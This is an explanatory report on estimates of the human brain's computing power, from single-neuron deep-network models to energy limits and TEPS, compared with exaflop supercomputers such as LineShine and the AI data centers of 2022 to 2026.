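The main evidence for a much higher figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (preprint 2019, published 2021). They fed random signals into the 1,278 synaptic inputs of a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict the model neuron's voltage, and whether it fired, in each millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers, each 128 channels wide, which accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

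Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effect on the cell lasts unusually long. When the team removed these receptors' currents from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it.

Carlsmith works out the cost from the size of the layers. Each one looks back over 35 time steps:

first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million

other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million

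That makes about 9 million multiplications per millisecond, each followed by an addition, or roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his main range and more than 700 times LineShine's peak.

The total assumes that every neuron is as complicated as this one. Only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex, and they alone would need 3 × 10^20. Beniaguev and colleagues expect that a smaller network could also imitate the cell, so their result is an upper limit on the computing power needed. They predicted individual spikes to the millisecond, which the brain's tasks may not require. They also imitated a model of the cell rather than a living cell, and the model's accuracy is uncertain.

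Carlsmith adds that needing a large network to predict something does not mean the thing can do what the network can. A hurricane, for example, cannot do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues propose testing this directly by training a real neuron on a task such a network can learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, an Open Philanthropy advisor, was very skeptical that a neuron could do it.

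There is also an argument from anatomy that a neuron's branches should add little. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs and no branches. Adding up the inputs takes 1,000 operations, and deciding the output takes perhaps 10 more. Now divide the inputs among 10 branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and transforms the sum before passing it on:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120

The branches increase the computation by only 11%. Because they form a tree, there can't be more branches than inputs, which limits the increase to roughly tenfold. The example's weakness is that it counts all 1,000 inputs at every step. Only about one input is active in each millisecond, so if the program processes only arriving spikes, recomputing 100 branches every time could increase the computation a hundredfold or more.

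The mouse-cortex simulation on Fugaku provides a check on the last two rows of the table of neuron models. It divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments and took about 2.6 × 10^10 operations per neuron for each simulated second, close to the figure for the deep network. Carlsmith's guess for a detailed model is about 400 times the simulation's figure. He based it on a report that the deep network ran some 2,000 times faster than the neuron model it imitated, but running time depends on software and hardware as well as the number of operations. The 10^24 in the table is therefore probably far too high.

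### Scaling up from parts of the brain

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, to which he assigned 10^9 instructions per second. He considered its detection of edges and movement, but neuroscientists have since found that the retina also anticipates motion, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. Newer programs are designed to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain, and they require far more computing power.

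Carlsmith examines two of these models. One, trained on salamander retinas, needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict a single output cell. Most of that computation can be shared between cells, so the figure falls to about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell if 2,500 cells share the network. The other, trained on primate retinas, needs about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell if nothing is shared. For a million output cells, the first model would need about 10^13 FLOP/s and the second about 10^14, which are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's figure.

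Scaling up to the whole brain by neuron count multiplies this figure by at least 1,000, and scaling by synapse count multiplies it by up to a million, so the brain would need between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s. These estimates could be too low, because both networks were trained on small black-and-white images and do not yet fully match the retina. They could also be too high, because nobody designed the networks to be efficient. Carlsmith treats these estimates as weak evidence.

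The size of the retina is in dispute. Sarpeshkar, an engineer who studies low-power computing, gives an area of 25 square centimeters and a thickness of 0.16 millimeters, for a volume of 0.4 cubic centimeters. With those figures, the brain is less than 4,000 times as large as the retina, rather than the 100,000 times Moravec assumed, and his method gives about 4 × 10^12 instead of 10^14.

Estimates based on other brain functions are lower than those based on the new retina programs. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil derived 10^14 calculations per second from software that locates sounds and 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. In 2019 Eric Drexler compared programs for image recognition, speech and translation with the brain regions that do similar work. He concluded that petaflop machines "exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain". His conclusion depends on how much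 of a region's work each program does. A program that names the objects in photographs does only part of what the visual cortex does, and nobody knows how large a part.

### The energy limit

Physics sets a minimum cost for erasing information. An erased bit could have been 0 or 1 and ends up in one fixed state, so a record of the past disappears from the memory. Landauer's principle states that this must release a certain amount of heat, which depends only on the temperature T and on Boltzmann's constant k. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is

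k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

Carlsmith quotes a higher limit of 1.6 × 10^22 from a 2016 paper by Sandberg, who put the minimum at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. That minimum is probably a mistake, because the formula gives it only if the base-10 logarithm of 2 is used instead of the natural logarithm.

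The limit is loose because neurons use far more energy than the minimum. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times as much. Dividing the limit by those factors gives 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 bits a second, which happens to fall within Carlsmith's main range. This does not independently confirm his range, which is in floating-point operations rather than bits. Some biological processes are also much more efficient, such as protein assembly, which uses at most about ten times the minimum energy.

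An erasure is also different from a floating-point operation. An ordinary 8-bit addition replaces two numbers with their sum, which erases about 8 bits. In principle, a computer could avoid using energy for erasure by keeping the information needed to run each step backward, but no practical machine works this way.

The limit also applies only to the brain's own computation, and simulating the brain on a computer could take more. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a simulation at the metabolome level would need 10^25 FLOP/s, more than 1,000 times the limit. A program that follows every chemical reaction can exceed the limit because it calculates many things the brain never uses as information. Treating the limit as a ceiling on the computing power a simulation needs therefore assumes that software could skip all of these calculations.

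Even so, the limit tells against the highest figure from single neurons. If a brain performed 2 × 10^21 additions and multiplications a second and discarded 8 bits in each, the minimum power would be

2 × 10^21 × 8 × 3 × 10^-21 = 48 watts

Even at perfect efficiency, this is more than twice what the brain uses, so neurons cannot be doing the deep network's arithmetic the way a computer does. Either a much smaller calculation would reproduce their useful output, or they get the same result from physical processes that use little energy in a cell but take many operations to calculate.

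### Measuring communication instead

Brain simulations on supercomputers spend much of their time moving data, which FLOP/s do not measure. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses traversed edges per second (TEPS) instead. The unit comes from Graph 500, a benchmark in which a computer follows the links, or edges, between points in a huge random network. The points are scattered across the machine's memory, so the score depends mostly on how fast the machine can fetch and send data.

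In a brain, the neurons are the points and the synapses are the links. A spike that crosses a synapse counts as one traversal:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 per second

The best score in November 2014 was 0.23 × 10^14, by Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore, which was just inside the brain's estimated range and about 1/28 of the upper end. AI Impacts estimated that matching the brain cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour and expected the cost to fall below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years.

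One reason to measure the brain's communication is that spikes are easier to count than operations, since nobody knows how the brain represents its calculations. Another is that the brain seems to use much of its energy to move signals. AI Impacts estimates that communication takes at least 10% of the brain's energy, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a 2026 paper, puts it at about 95% of the energy that neurons use.

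The comparison assumes that following a link is equivalent to sending a spike, and that communication within neurons does not matter. The largest benchmark network had 2.2 × 10^12 points with an average of 32 links each, or about 3.5 × 10^13 links in total, since each link joins two points. The brain has a twentieth as many points but five to nine times as many links. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, and the brain may even be the easier case because more of its links are probably short.

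AI Impacts also converted its figure into 0.9 × 10^16 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, using the ratio in a few existing computers of about 1.7 billion traversals a second for every teraflop. This is almost 600 operations for each spike that crosses a synapse, compared with 1 to 100 in the mechanistic method. The number is higher because supercomputers have far more capacity for arithmetic than for moving data, and there is no reason to expect the same balance in a brain. The result is also not independent of the mechanistic method, because both start by multiplying the number of synapses by firing rates.

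### Whether FLOP/s is the wrong unit

Critics object that a brain has no speed in FLOP/s because it does not do arithmetic on floating-point numbers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that any FLOP/s figure for the brain needs some translation, and that a neuron's behavior can depend on the exact timing of signals, its chemical surroundings and chance.

Carlsmith accepts the premise but not the conclusion. He asks how many operations a computer would need to do the same tasks as the brain, which has an answer even if nothing in the brain resembles an operation. Similarly, one can ask how many bricks it would take to build a bridge that carries the same traffic as a steel one. He does reject talk of the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain. The phrase could mean the fewest operations that any program would need, the number needed by a program that works like a brain, or the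 number needed by a program that engineers could find. These numbers may be very different.

Another objection is that the brain can do some operations with very little hardware. In an analog circuit, joining two wires adds their currents, while a digital chip needs many transistors to add two numbers. If the brain relies on such shortcuts, a digital computer might need an enormous number of operations to reproduce them. The correct estimate would then be much higher than 10^15, though it could still be expressed in FLOP/s.

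The most important practical objection is that arithmetic is often not what limits a machine. Carlsmith assumes that a computer has as much memory and communication speed as the program can use, so he says his estimate alone cannot show that a particular computer could match a brain. Supercomputers running brain models fall far short of this assumption. The LineShine simulation ran at 1.1% of peak speed. At that efficiency, a computer would need a peak speed of about 9 × 10^16 operations a second to perform 10^15.

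### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Estimates in recent papers still differ by several powers of ten. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which asks how many artificial minds the world's computers could run, adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 to express a civilization's computing power in brains, but presents this unit as a reference, not a claim that so much computing would reproduce a mind. It gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17, which omits the lower half of Carlsmith's range and all the estimates for detailed emulation. It also gives the number of distinguishable states per synapse as about 4.7, but by Carlsmith's account the measurement it cites was 4.7 bits, which would be about 26 states.

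*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher figure, 86 petaflops to 1.72 exaflops. The range follows from 86 billion neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 operations per firing, and 1,000 to 2,000 firings a second:

86 × 10^9 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 8.6 × 10^16

86 × 10^9 × 10,000 × 2,000 = 1.72 × 10^18

The calculation uses the maximum firing rate, which is set by the one-half to one millisecond a neuron needs to recover between spikes. The result is therefore like a supercomputer's peak performance, which assumes that every part is working all the time. A real brain could not supply enough energy for that. At Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the same formula gives 8.6 × 10^12 to 8.6 × 10^14. The paper's second calculation, which it describes as equivalent, gives 6.24 exaflops, more than three times the top of its first range.

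Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows which biological details matter. Stephen Larson, who works on a simulation of the roundworm *C. elegans*, suggested to Carlsmith that researchers could find out by first making a simulation that behaves like the real animal, then removing details one at a time until it no longer does. The worm has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Larson said in 2020 that no model yet captured even half of its behavior.

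## 2022 to 2026: exaflop machines and AI data centers

After Frontier passed an exaflop in June 2022, the Linpack speed record took four years to double, reaching 2.2 exaflops with LineShine. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, finds that the speed of the leading computers built for AI has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2019. If that pace held, they became about 39 times as fast in the same four years. The largest of them do not appear on the TOP500 list.

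### The five exaflop machines

Five machines on the November 2026 list reach an exaflop on Linpack. The speeds and power draws below come from TOP500.

| Machine | Country | Main chips | Linpack (exaflops) | Share of peak | Power (megawatts) | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | LX2 processors | 2.198 | 80% | 42.2 | 52 |
| El Capitan | US | AMD MI300A | 1.809 | 64% | 29.7 | 61 |
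| Frontier | US | AMD GPUs | 1.353 | 66% | 24.6 | 55 |
| Aurora | US | Intel GPUs | 1.012 | 51% | 38.7 | 26 |
| JUPITER | Germany | Nvidia GH200 | 1.000 | 82% | 15.8 | 63 |

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, led the list from November 2024 until LineShine replaced it. Each of its MI300A chips combines 24 CPU cores and a GPU in one package. Aurora, which Intel built for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, reaches only half its peak speed on Linpack and does about half as many Linpack operations per watt as LineShine. It does better on HPL-MxP, which uses lower-precision arithmetic. Its 11.6 exaflops there is second only to El Capitan's 16.7.

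JUPITER, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, reached exactly one exaflop in November 2025. insideHPC calls it the first certified exaflop machine outside the United States. Each of its GH200 chips combines an ordinary processor with an Nvidia GPU, and it uses the least power of the five machines.

Energy efficiency has risen slowly since Frontier. Frontier did 53 billion operations per joule in 2023, and JUPITER does 63 billion, about 20% more. In the ten years before that, the efficiency of the leading machines doubled about every two years. Electricity use now rises almost in proportion to speed.

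### How LineShine took first place without accelerators

El Capitan has a slightly higher peak than LineShine, but LineShine reaches a much larger share of its peak on Linpack, 80%. If El Capitan also reached 80%, it would run at 2.27 exaflops and still be first.

LineShine's processors contain matrix units that do the work GPUs do in other machines. A matrix instruction uses each number eight times, compared with once for a vector instruction. Without the matrix units' fourfold speed advantage, LineShine would have scored about 0.55 exaflops and ranked seventh, assuming it still ran at 80% of peak.

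Putting these units inside the processor also avoids copying data between processors and GPUs. SYSU (2026), the university of LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, presents this as the design's main advantage. An LX2 reads its fastest memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that processors in CNIS, a Chinese machine with separate accelerators, send data to those accelerators at 64 gigabytes per second.

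But the fast memory holds only 32 gigabytes per processor. The other 256 gigabytes are in slower memory, which has a measured bandwidth of 250 gigabytes per second for the whole chip, according to Lockwood. LineShine therefore has a bottleneck between its two kinds of memory. The matrix in its Linpack run was about eight times as large as all the fast memory combined. This barely slowed the run because Linpack reuses each number so often, but a brain simulation reuses very few of its numbers.

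LineShine also uses more electricity than its rivals. It is 22% faster than El Capitan but draws 42% more power, and 62% faster than Frontier but draws 72% more. Its 45,360 processors alone would draw 31 megawatts at their rated 690 watts each. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the Top500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* stresses that China built the machine under sanctions and without Western accelerators. Restrictions on chipmaking may explain the lower efficiency, but Dongarra could not say who makes the LX2 or by what process.

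### The November 2026 list

The 68th TOP500 list, announced on 16 November, had the same ten fastest machines as the June list (TOP500, 2026). Only 27 of its 500 machines were new, the fewest ever. The list a year earlier had 45 new machines, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). At 27 new machines every six months, replacing all 500 would take more than nine years.

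Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* gives the combined Linpack speed as 19.57 exaflops, up 4.4% in six months. The total has doubled every 24 months on average since November 2020, about as fast as in the seven years before. At the rate of the last six months, doubling would take eight years, but half a year is too short to show a trend.

Growth at the bottom of the list has slowed far more. A machine needed 2.857 petaflops to qualify in November 2026, up from 1.32 petaflops six years earlier, a doubling time of 65 months. The list's total performance kept growing because a few very large machines joined, and the five exaflop machines now supply 38% of that total. Most of the small gain in November also came from two new machines, Hangang in South Korea (343 petaflops) and Lux at Oak Ridge (221 petaflops).

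TOP500 attributes the low turnover to AI. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes TOP500 as saying that "growth has indeed shifted toward AI factories", its term for the largest AI data centers. TOP500 also cites an estimate that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. ITPro adds that these companies buy so much memory and other hardware that everyone else has trouble getting it.

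A shortage could well explain why the number of new machines fell from 45 to 27 in a year. But the 71% is a measure of who owns AI chips, not evidence that laboratories tried to buy supercomputers and failed. The Next Platform attributed the weak list of November 2025 to laboratories being between upgrades and funding rounds. The AI boom also can't explain the slowdown that began between 2008 and 2013, long before companies were buying AI chips on this scale.

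### Why the list misses the largest computers

Owners decide whether to submit results to the TOP500. The Next Platform names China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois as two that had not done so. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) gives peaks of 1.6 exaflops for Tianhe-3 and 1.5 for New Sunway, two unlisted Chinese machines. At 80% of peak they would rank just below Frontier. CNIS, with 45,056 accelerators, is also unlisted. The others remain off the list even though LineShine is now on it. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) counts 18 Chinese systems in November 2026, compared with 227 in November 2019.

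The AI data centers missing from the list are far larger than these machines. Their owners sell computing time or train AI models, so they probably gain little from being listed. Microsoft did submit a result for Eagle, which ranks seventh with 561 petaflops. Eagle uses Nvidia's H100, a GPU for AI that has become a standard unit for comparing data centers.

TOP500 does not list the number of H100s in Eagle, but the core count reveals it. An H100 counts as 132 cores, and each server has eight of them plus 96 ordinary cores, or 1,152 in all:

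2,073,600 / 1,152 = 1,800 servers, or 14,400 H100s

Each H100 contributes about 39 teraflops to Eagle's Linpack speed. A million H100s running at that rate would reach 39 exaflops, twice the combined speed of all 500 machines on the list. No one has run Linpack on a million GPUs, and communication between them would probably lower the rate, but even at half Eagle's rate per GPU they would match the list's combined speed.

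### How fast AI computers are growing

Growth of 2.5 times a year means a doubling every 9.1 months. Even before 2013, the fastest supercomputer's speed doubled only about every 13 months.

Epoch AI's figures are calculated peaks. Its table records the type and number of chips in each system, and multiplying the number by the peak speed of one chip gives the total. For Colossus 2 in Memphis, which xAI planned to finish in 2026, the calculation is

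550,000 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic

When a company has announced only a site's power supply, Epoch AI estimates the speed from the megawatts and the year of completion. The year matters because later chips should do more operations per watt. The table also shows how certain each project is and whether its chips form a single cluster, though this is unclear for several planned sites. Separate clusters cannot all work on one problem the way a supercomputer's chips do when running Linpack.

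Epoch AI's table, compiled from 2025 sources, put Colossus 2 at 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 760,000, a total of 2.16 million. ITPro reports a later Epoch AI figure of 2,120,369 for November 2026, apparently for the two sites together. If so, the planned total for 2026 was accurate to within about 2%.

The two are the largest of 96 sites, which together have the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s. TOP500 also cites a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, but that rate is for the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter, not for the largest computers.

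### Comparing a million H100s with LineShine

Colossus 2 and Abilene average about a million H100 equivalents each. Epoch AI credits an H100 with just under 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so such a site has a peak of

10^6 × 0.98 × 10^15 ≈ 10^21 FLOP/s

This is 450 times LineShine's Linpack speed, but the comparison sets a calculated 16-bit peak against a measured 64-bit result. Using the same measure for both shrinks the gap:

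| Measure | A million H100s (exaflops) | LineShine (exaflops) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak against 64-bit Linpack | 980 | 2.2 | 450 |
| 16-bit peak for both | 980 | 11 | 90 |
| 64-bit peak for both | 59 | 2.7 | 21 |
| 64-bit Linpack for both | 39 (scaled up from Eagle) | 2.2 | 18 |

The ratio depends on the precision because the chips divide their hardware differently between 16-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. An H100 does about 17 times as many operations per second in 16-bit as in 64-bit, and an LX2 only four times as many, so no single factor converts one precision to the other for every machine. In a like-for-like comparison, AI training systems have between one and two orders of magnitude more computing than scientific supercomputers. The Next Platform overstates the gap when it writes that they have "many orders of magnitude more computing".

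Newer AI chips favor low-precision arithmetic even more heavily. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists Lux's peak at 317 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, 20 exaflops in 8-bit and 40 exaflops in 4-bit. Its 8-bit speed is 63 times its 64-bit speed, compared with about 33 times for an H100 and 15 times for LineShine. Linpack, which measures 64-bit speed, therefore captures less and less of what these machines can do. The 64-bit rows in the table also overstate the speed of a site that reaches a million H100 equivalents with newer chips, because H100 equivalents count only low-precision speed.

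### Which precision a brain comparison needs

The right precision for the comparison depends on what the brain estimate counts. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough for his estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, so it should be compared with a machine's low-precision speed. LineShine's is about 40 billion billion operations per second, instead of 2.7 billion billion. The difference is nearly four doublings, or about five years of growth at the average rate since 1993.

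A program that follows the voltage of each neuron in small time steps needs longer numbers. Suppose a neuron is at −65 millivolts and its resting voltage is 5 millivolts higher. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds and a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the leak raises the voltage at each step by

(0.1 / 20) × 5 = 0.025 millivolts

In the standard 16-bit format, representable numbers near −65 are 0.0625 apart, so the computer rounds the new voltage back to −65 and the neuron's voltage never changes. In 32-bit arithmetic, the spacing is more than 8,000 times finer and the problem disappears. A program can also mix formats, storing synapse strengths in 8 bits and voltages in 32.

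Simulations like the one on LineShine are limited mostly by memory speed, so using numbers with fewer bits may help them more by saving memory than by speeding up arithmetic. The same memory can deliver eight times as many 8-bit numbers per second as 64-bit ones. But a detailed simulation that needs 10^22 FLOP/s, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for electrophysiology, cannot be assumed to run at the 16-bit peak speed of an AI data center.

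### Machines planned for 2027 to 2030

In November 2025, The Next Platform counted nine machines that the US Energy Department was funding over the following few years at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Los Alamos. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Oak Ridge's next leading supercomputer, Discovery, is due for delivery in 2028, but gives no target speed. France is to get Alice Recoque, which ITPro describes as the country's first exaflop machine and Europe's second.

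If the Linpack record keeps doubling every 26 months, as it has on average since 2013, it will reach about 4.2 exaflops in mid-2028. A machine that fast would draw 66 megawatts at JUPITER's efficiency, or 57 megawatts at the efficiency of KAIROS, a small French machine that leads TOP500's efficiency ranking with 73 gigaflops per watt.

AI companies plan on a different scale. Epoch AI's table includes these projects:

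| Site | Planned year | Power (megawatts) | H100 equivalents (millions) | 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, phase 3 (US) | 2027 | 2,200 | 5.1 | 5 × 10^21 |
| Reliance, Jamnagar (India) | 2027 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Planned cluster in South Korea | 2028 | 3,000 | 5.1 | 5 × 10^21 |
| Fluidstack campus (France) | 2028 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| Stargate UAE, phase 2 | 2029 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10^21 |
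| Meta, Louisiana (US) | 2030 | 2,260 | 5.1 | 5 × 10^21 |
| UAE–US campus, phase 2 (Abu Dhabi) | 2030 | 5,000 | 20 | 2 × 10^22 |

The full Abilene site would have 52 times LineShine's power supply, and the Abu Dhabi campus 118 times. The speeds could well be off by a factor of two, because the table gives the French campus half the speed of the Emirati one a year later for the same 1,000 megawatts. Epoch AI calls most of the larger estimates very rough, and it relied on rumored chip specifications for Abilene.

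Europe's public spending plans for AI computing are smaller than SpaceX's. *China Reclaims Global Supercomputing Crown With LineShine Debut* (Pandey, 2026) describes a €20 billion European Union program to build "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI processors each. The leading AI facilities that the program is meant to surpass have at most 25,000. SpaceX, which now owns Colossus 2, plans to spend more than $74 billion on two American computing campuses, according to Qazinform.

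If the largest AI site grew 2.5 times a year from Colossus 2's planned 1.4 million H100 equivalents, it would reach 3.5 million in 2027 and 55 million in 2030. Abilene would be ahead of that pace if it opened on time, but the Abu Dhabi campus would reach little more than a third of the 2030 figure. Companies may still announce larger sites, but with only the projects in the table, the largest site would double in size about every 12 to 13 months between 2026 and 2030, compared with every nine months at the faster pace.

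## How the forecasts turned out and what they say about AI

In June 2020 Fugaku passed the highest 1990s estimate of the brain's computing power, Bostrom's unrounded 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second. The forecasters predicted fairly well when the hardware would arrive, but their forecasts for AI were less accurate. A supercomputer exceeded Moravec's estimate of 10^14 in 2005, but no human-level AI followed within the ten years that Bostrom allowed for researchers to get such machines.

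### When machines passed the brain estimates

| Speed (FLOP/s) | Source of the figure | Date forecast | Passed by peak | Passed on Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | 2004 to 2008 (Bostrom); by about 2008 (Moravec) | Blue Gene/L, June 2005 | Blue Gene/L, June 2005 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central figure, 2020 | End of 2004 (IBM); about 2014 (Pasadena workshop) | Roadrunner, June 2008 | Roadrunner, June 2008 |
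| 2 × 10^16 | Kurzweil, 1992 and 1999 | About 2010 | Sequoia, June 2012 | Tianhe-2, June 2013 |
| 10^17 | Bostrom, rounded | 2015 to 2024 (in 1998); before 2019 (in 2000) | TaihuLight, June 2016 | Summit, June 2018 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | Bostrom, unrounded | 2015 to 2024 | Fugaku, June 2020 | Fugaku, June 2020 |
| 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 2019 | Frontier, June 2022 | Frontier, June 2022 |

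The dates come from the TOP500 lists, so a machine may have reached its speed a few months earlier. IBM and the Pasadena workshop forecast a petaflop machine, not one that would match the brain. Kurzweil's date is the one he gave for supercomputers in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

Using peak speed instead of Linpack speed changes only two of the dates. Sequoia's peak speed in TOP500's June 2012 list was 20.13 petaflops, less than 1% above Kurzweil's figure, but its Linpack speed was 16.3 petaflops. Tianhe-2 passed the figure on both measures a year later. TaihuLight passed 10^17 flops on peak speed, at 125.4 petaflops, but reached only 93.0 petaflops on Linpack. Summit was the first to pass 10^17 on Linpack, at 122.3 petaflops.

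The precision of the arithmetic matters more. In June 2018 Summit had 26,136 GPUs, each capable of about 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 2.6 × 10^18 in total. By that measure, a machine passed 10^18 four years before Frontier and a year before the date Sandberg and Bostrom gave. They did not say which precision a spiking network needs.

The last date could also be earlier if machines missing from the list are counted. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) reports that, by many accounts, China already had two exaflop systems, one of which had been running for more than a year. If so, a machine passed 10^18 by early 2021.

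### Why Bostrom's ranges held

Bostrom calculated his ranges of dates from two doubling times, 12 and 18 months, so they hold if the average pace falls in between. The actual pace did, with the Linpack record doubling every 13.8 months from his December 1997 machine to Blue Gene/L in June 2005, and every 14.9 months from the same machine to Fugaku in June 2020.

His forecast was helped by the fast growth coming first. If performance had doubled every 26 months from the 1997 machine onward, as it has since 2013, it would not have reached 2.5 × 10^17 until 2035. He had warned that Moore's law would lose its predictive power after about 2012, and growth in the record slowed in 2013.

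Bostrom's forecast from 2000 also came true, although its starting point was Blue Gene, which IBM did not deliver on time. He had assumed that performance would double every two years after 2005, but the record doubled every 17 months from Roadrunner to Summit, which made up for the delay.

LineShine is about 1.5 doublings ahead of Bostrom's projection, which assumed that performance would double every 18 months. If the record keeps doubling every 26 months, it will fall behind that projection in about 2033.

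### Estimates that no listed machine has passed

The estimates from 10^19 upward all exceed LineShine's 2.198 exaflops on Linpack and its peak of 2.736 exaflops. They are for models of the brain more detailed than a network of simple spiking neurons.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Doublings beyond LineShine's Linpack speed | Date at 26 months per doubling | Date forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, nonlinear neurons and connections | 10^19 | 2.2 | 2031 | — |
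| Bostrom, Blue Brain level of detail | 2 × 10^19 | 3.2 | 2033 | About 2035 (diyhpl.us) |
| Deep networks imitating every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 9.8 | 2047 | — |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10^22 | 12.2 | 2052 | 2033 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10^25 | 22.1 | 2074 | 2044 |

The record would have to double about every seven months to reach 10^22 by 2033. The later dates in the table are extrapolations rather than forecasts, because nobody can count on a trend to last half a century. The largest AI data centers already exceed 10^21 in peak speed, but only in 16-bit arithmetic, which is too imprecise for a detailed simulation.

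### Moravec's cheap computer

Moravec cared more about affordable machines than about supercomputers. He expected computers suitable for humanlike robots to arrive in the 2020s, when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000.

Grace (2015) compared his chart with hardware prices at the time. His curve, extended to 2015, gave 2.3 million MIPS per $1,000, which she converted to about $1 per gigaflop. She estimated the market price at $3 per gigaflop, so hardware was about one and a half doublings behind the curve.

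By the same conversion, 100 million MIPS is about 43 teraflops. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, went on sale in October 2022 at $1,599. Its 32-bit peak is about 83 teraflops, or 52 teraflops per $1,000. Counting the card alone, Moravec's date for speed was right, but his forecast for memory was wrong. He expected a brain-scale machine to hold 100 trillion bytes, and the card holds 24 billion, about 1/4,000 as much.

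### The argument that AI lacked computing power

Moravec argued that the speed of researchers' computers sets the pace of progress in AI. In a passage Bostrom quotes, he pointed out that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS for several decades because budgets shrank as fast as computing became cheaper. Researchers had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations at the end of that decade. Then their computers got faster, from 10 MIPS in 1993 to more than 100 in 1997, and programs started to read text, recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country.

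Moravec saw the same pattern in robot vision. A computer running at 1 MIPS could follow a white line, 10 MIPS could track a patch of gray in a changing scene, and 100 MIPS could follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a rough sense of three-dimensional space.

Moravec's doctoral advisor, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held the opposite view. Moravec recalls that McCarthy thought the computers of the early 1970s were fast enough but the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

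Later programs support Moravec on the hardware. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It produces text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. Each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter:

2 × 175 × 10^9 = 3.5 × 10^11 operations

A machine performing a million operations per second would take four days to produce one token. McCarthy could still have been right that some unknown program would run on the old machines, but nobody has found it.

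Even if slow computers explain why AI failed, fast ones will not necessarily make it succeed. Bostrom came close to concluding that they would when he wrote that the cause of AI's past failure would no longer be present. Los Alamos also came close after Roadrunner ran PetaVision, a model of the human visual system. The laboratory's announcement, *Los Alamos Supercomputer Remains Fastest in World* (2008), claimed that this opened the door to "eventually achieving human-like cognitive performance". Roadrunner's speed matched Carlsmith's later central estimate for the brain, but the laboratory had no program that could use that speed to think.

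### When AI researchers got the hardware

Bostrom's ten-year lag implied that AI researchers would have machines capable of Moravec's 10^14 operations per second by 2014 to 2018 at the latest. In 2016 Nvidia began selling the DGX-1, a $129,000 computer with eight GPUs and a 16-bit peak of 170 teraflops, and delivered one of the first to OpenAI. That was 11 years after Blue Gene/L and within Bostrom's range.

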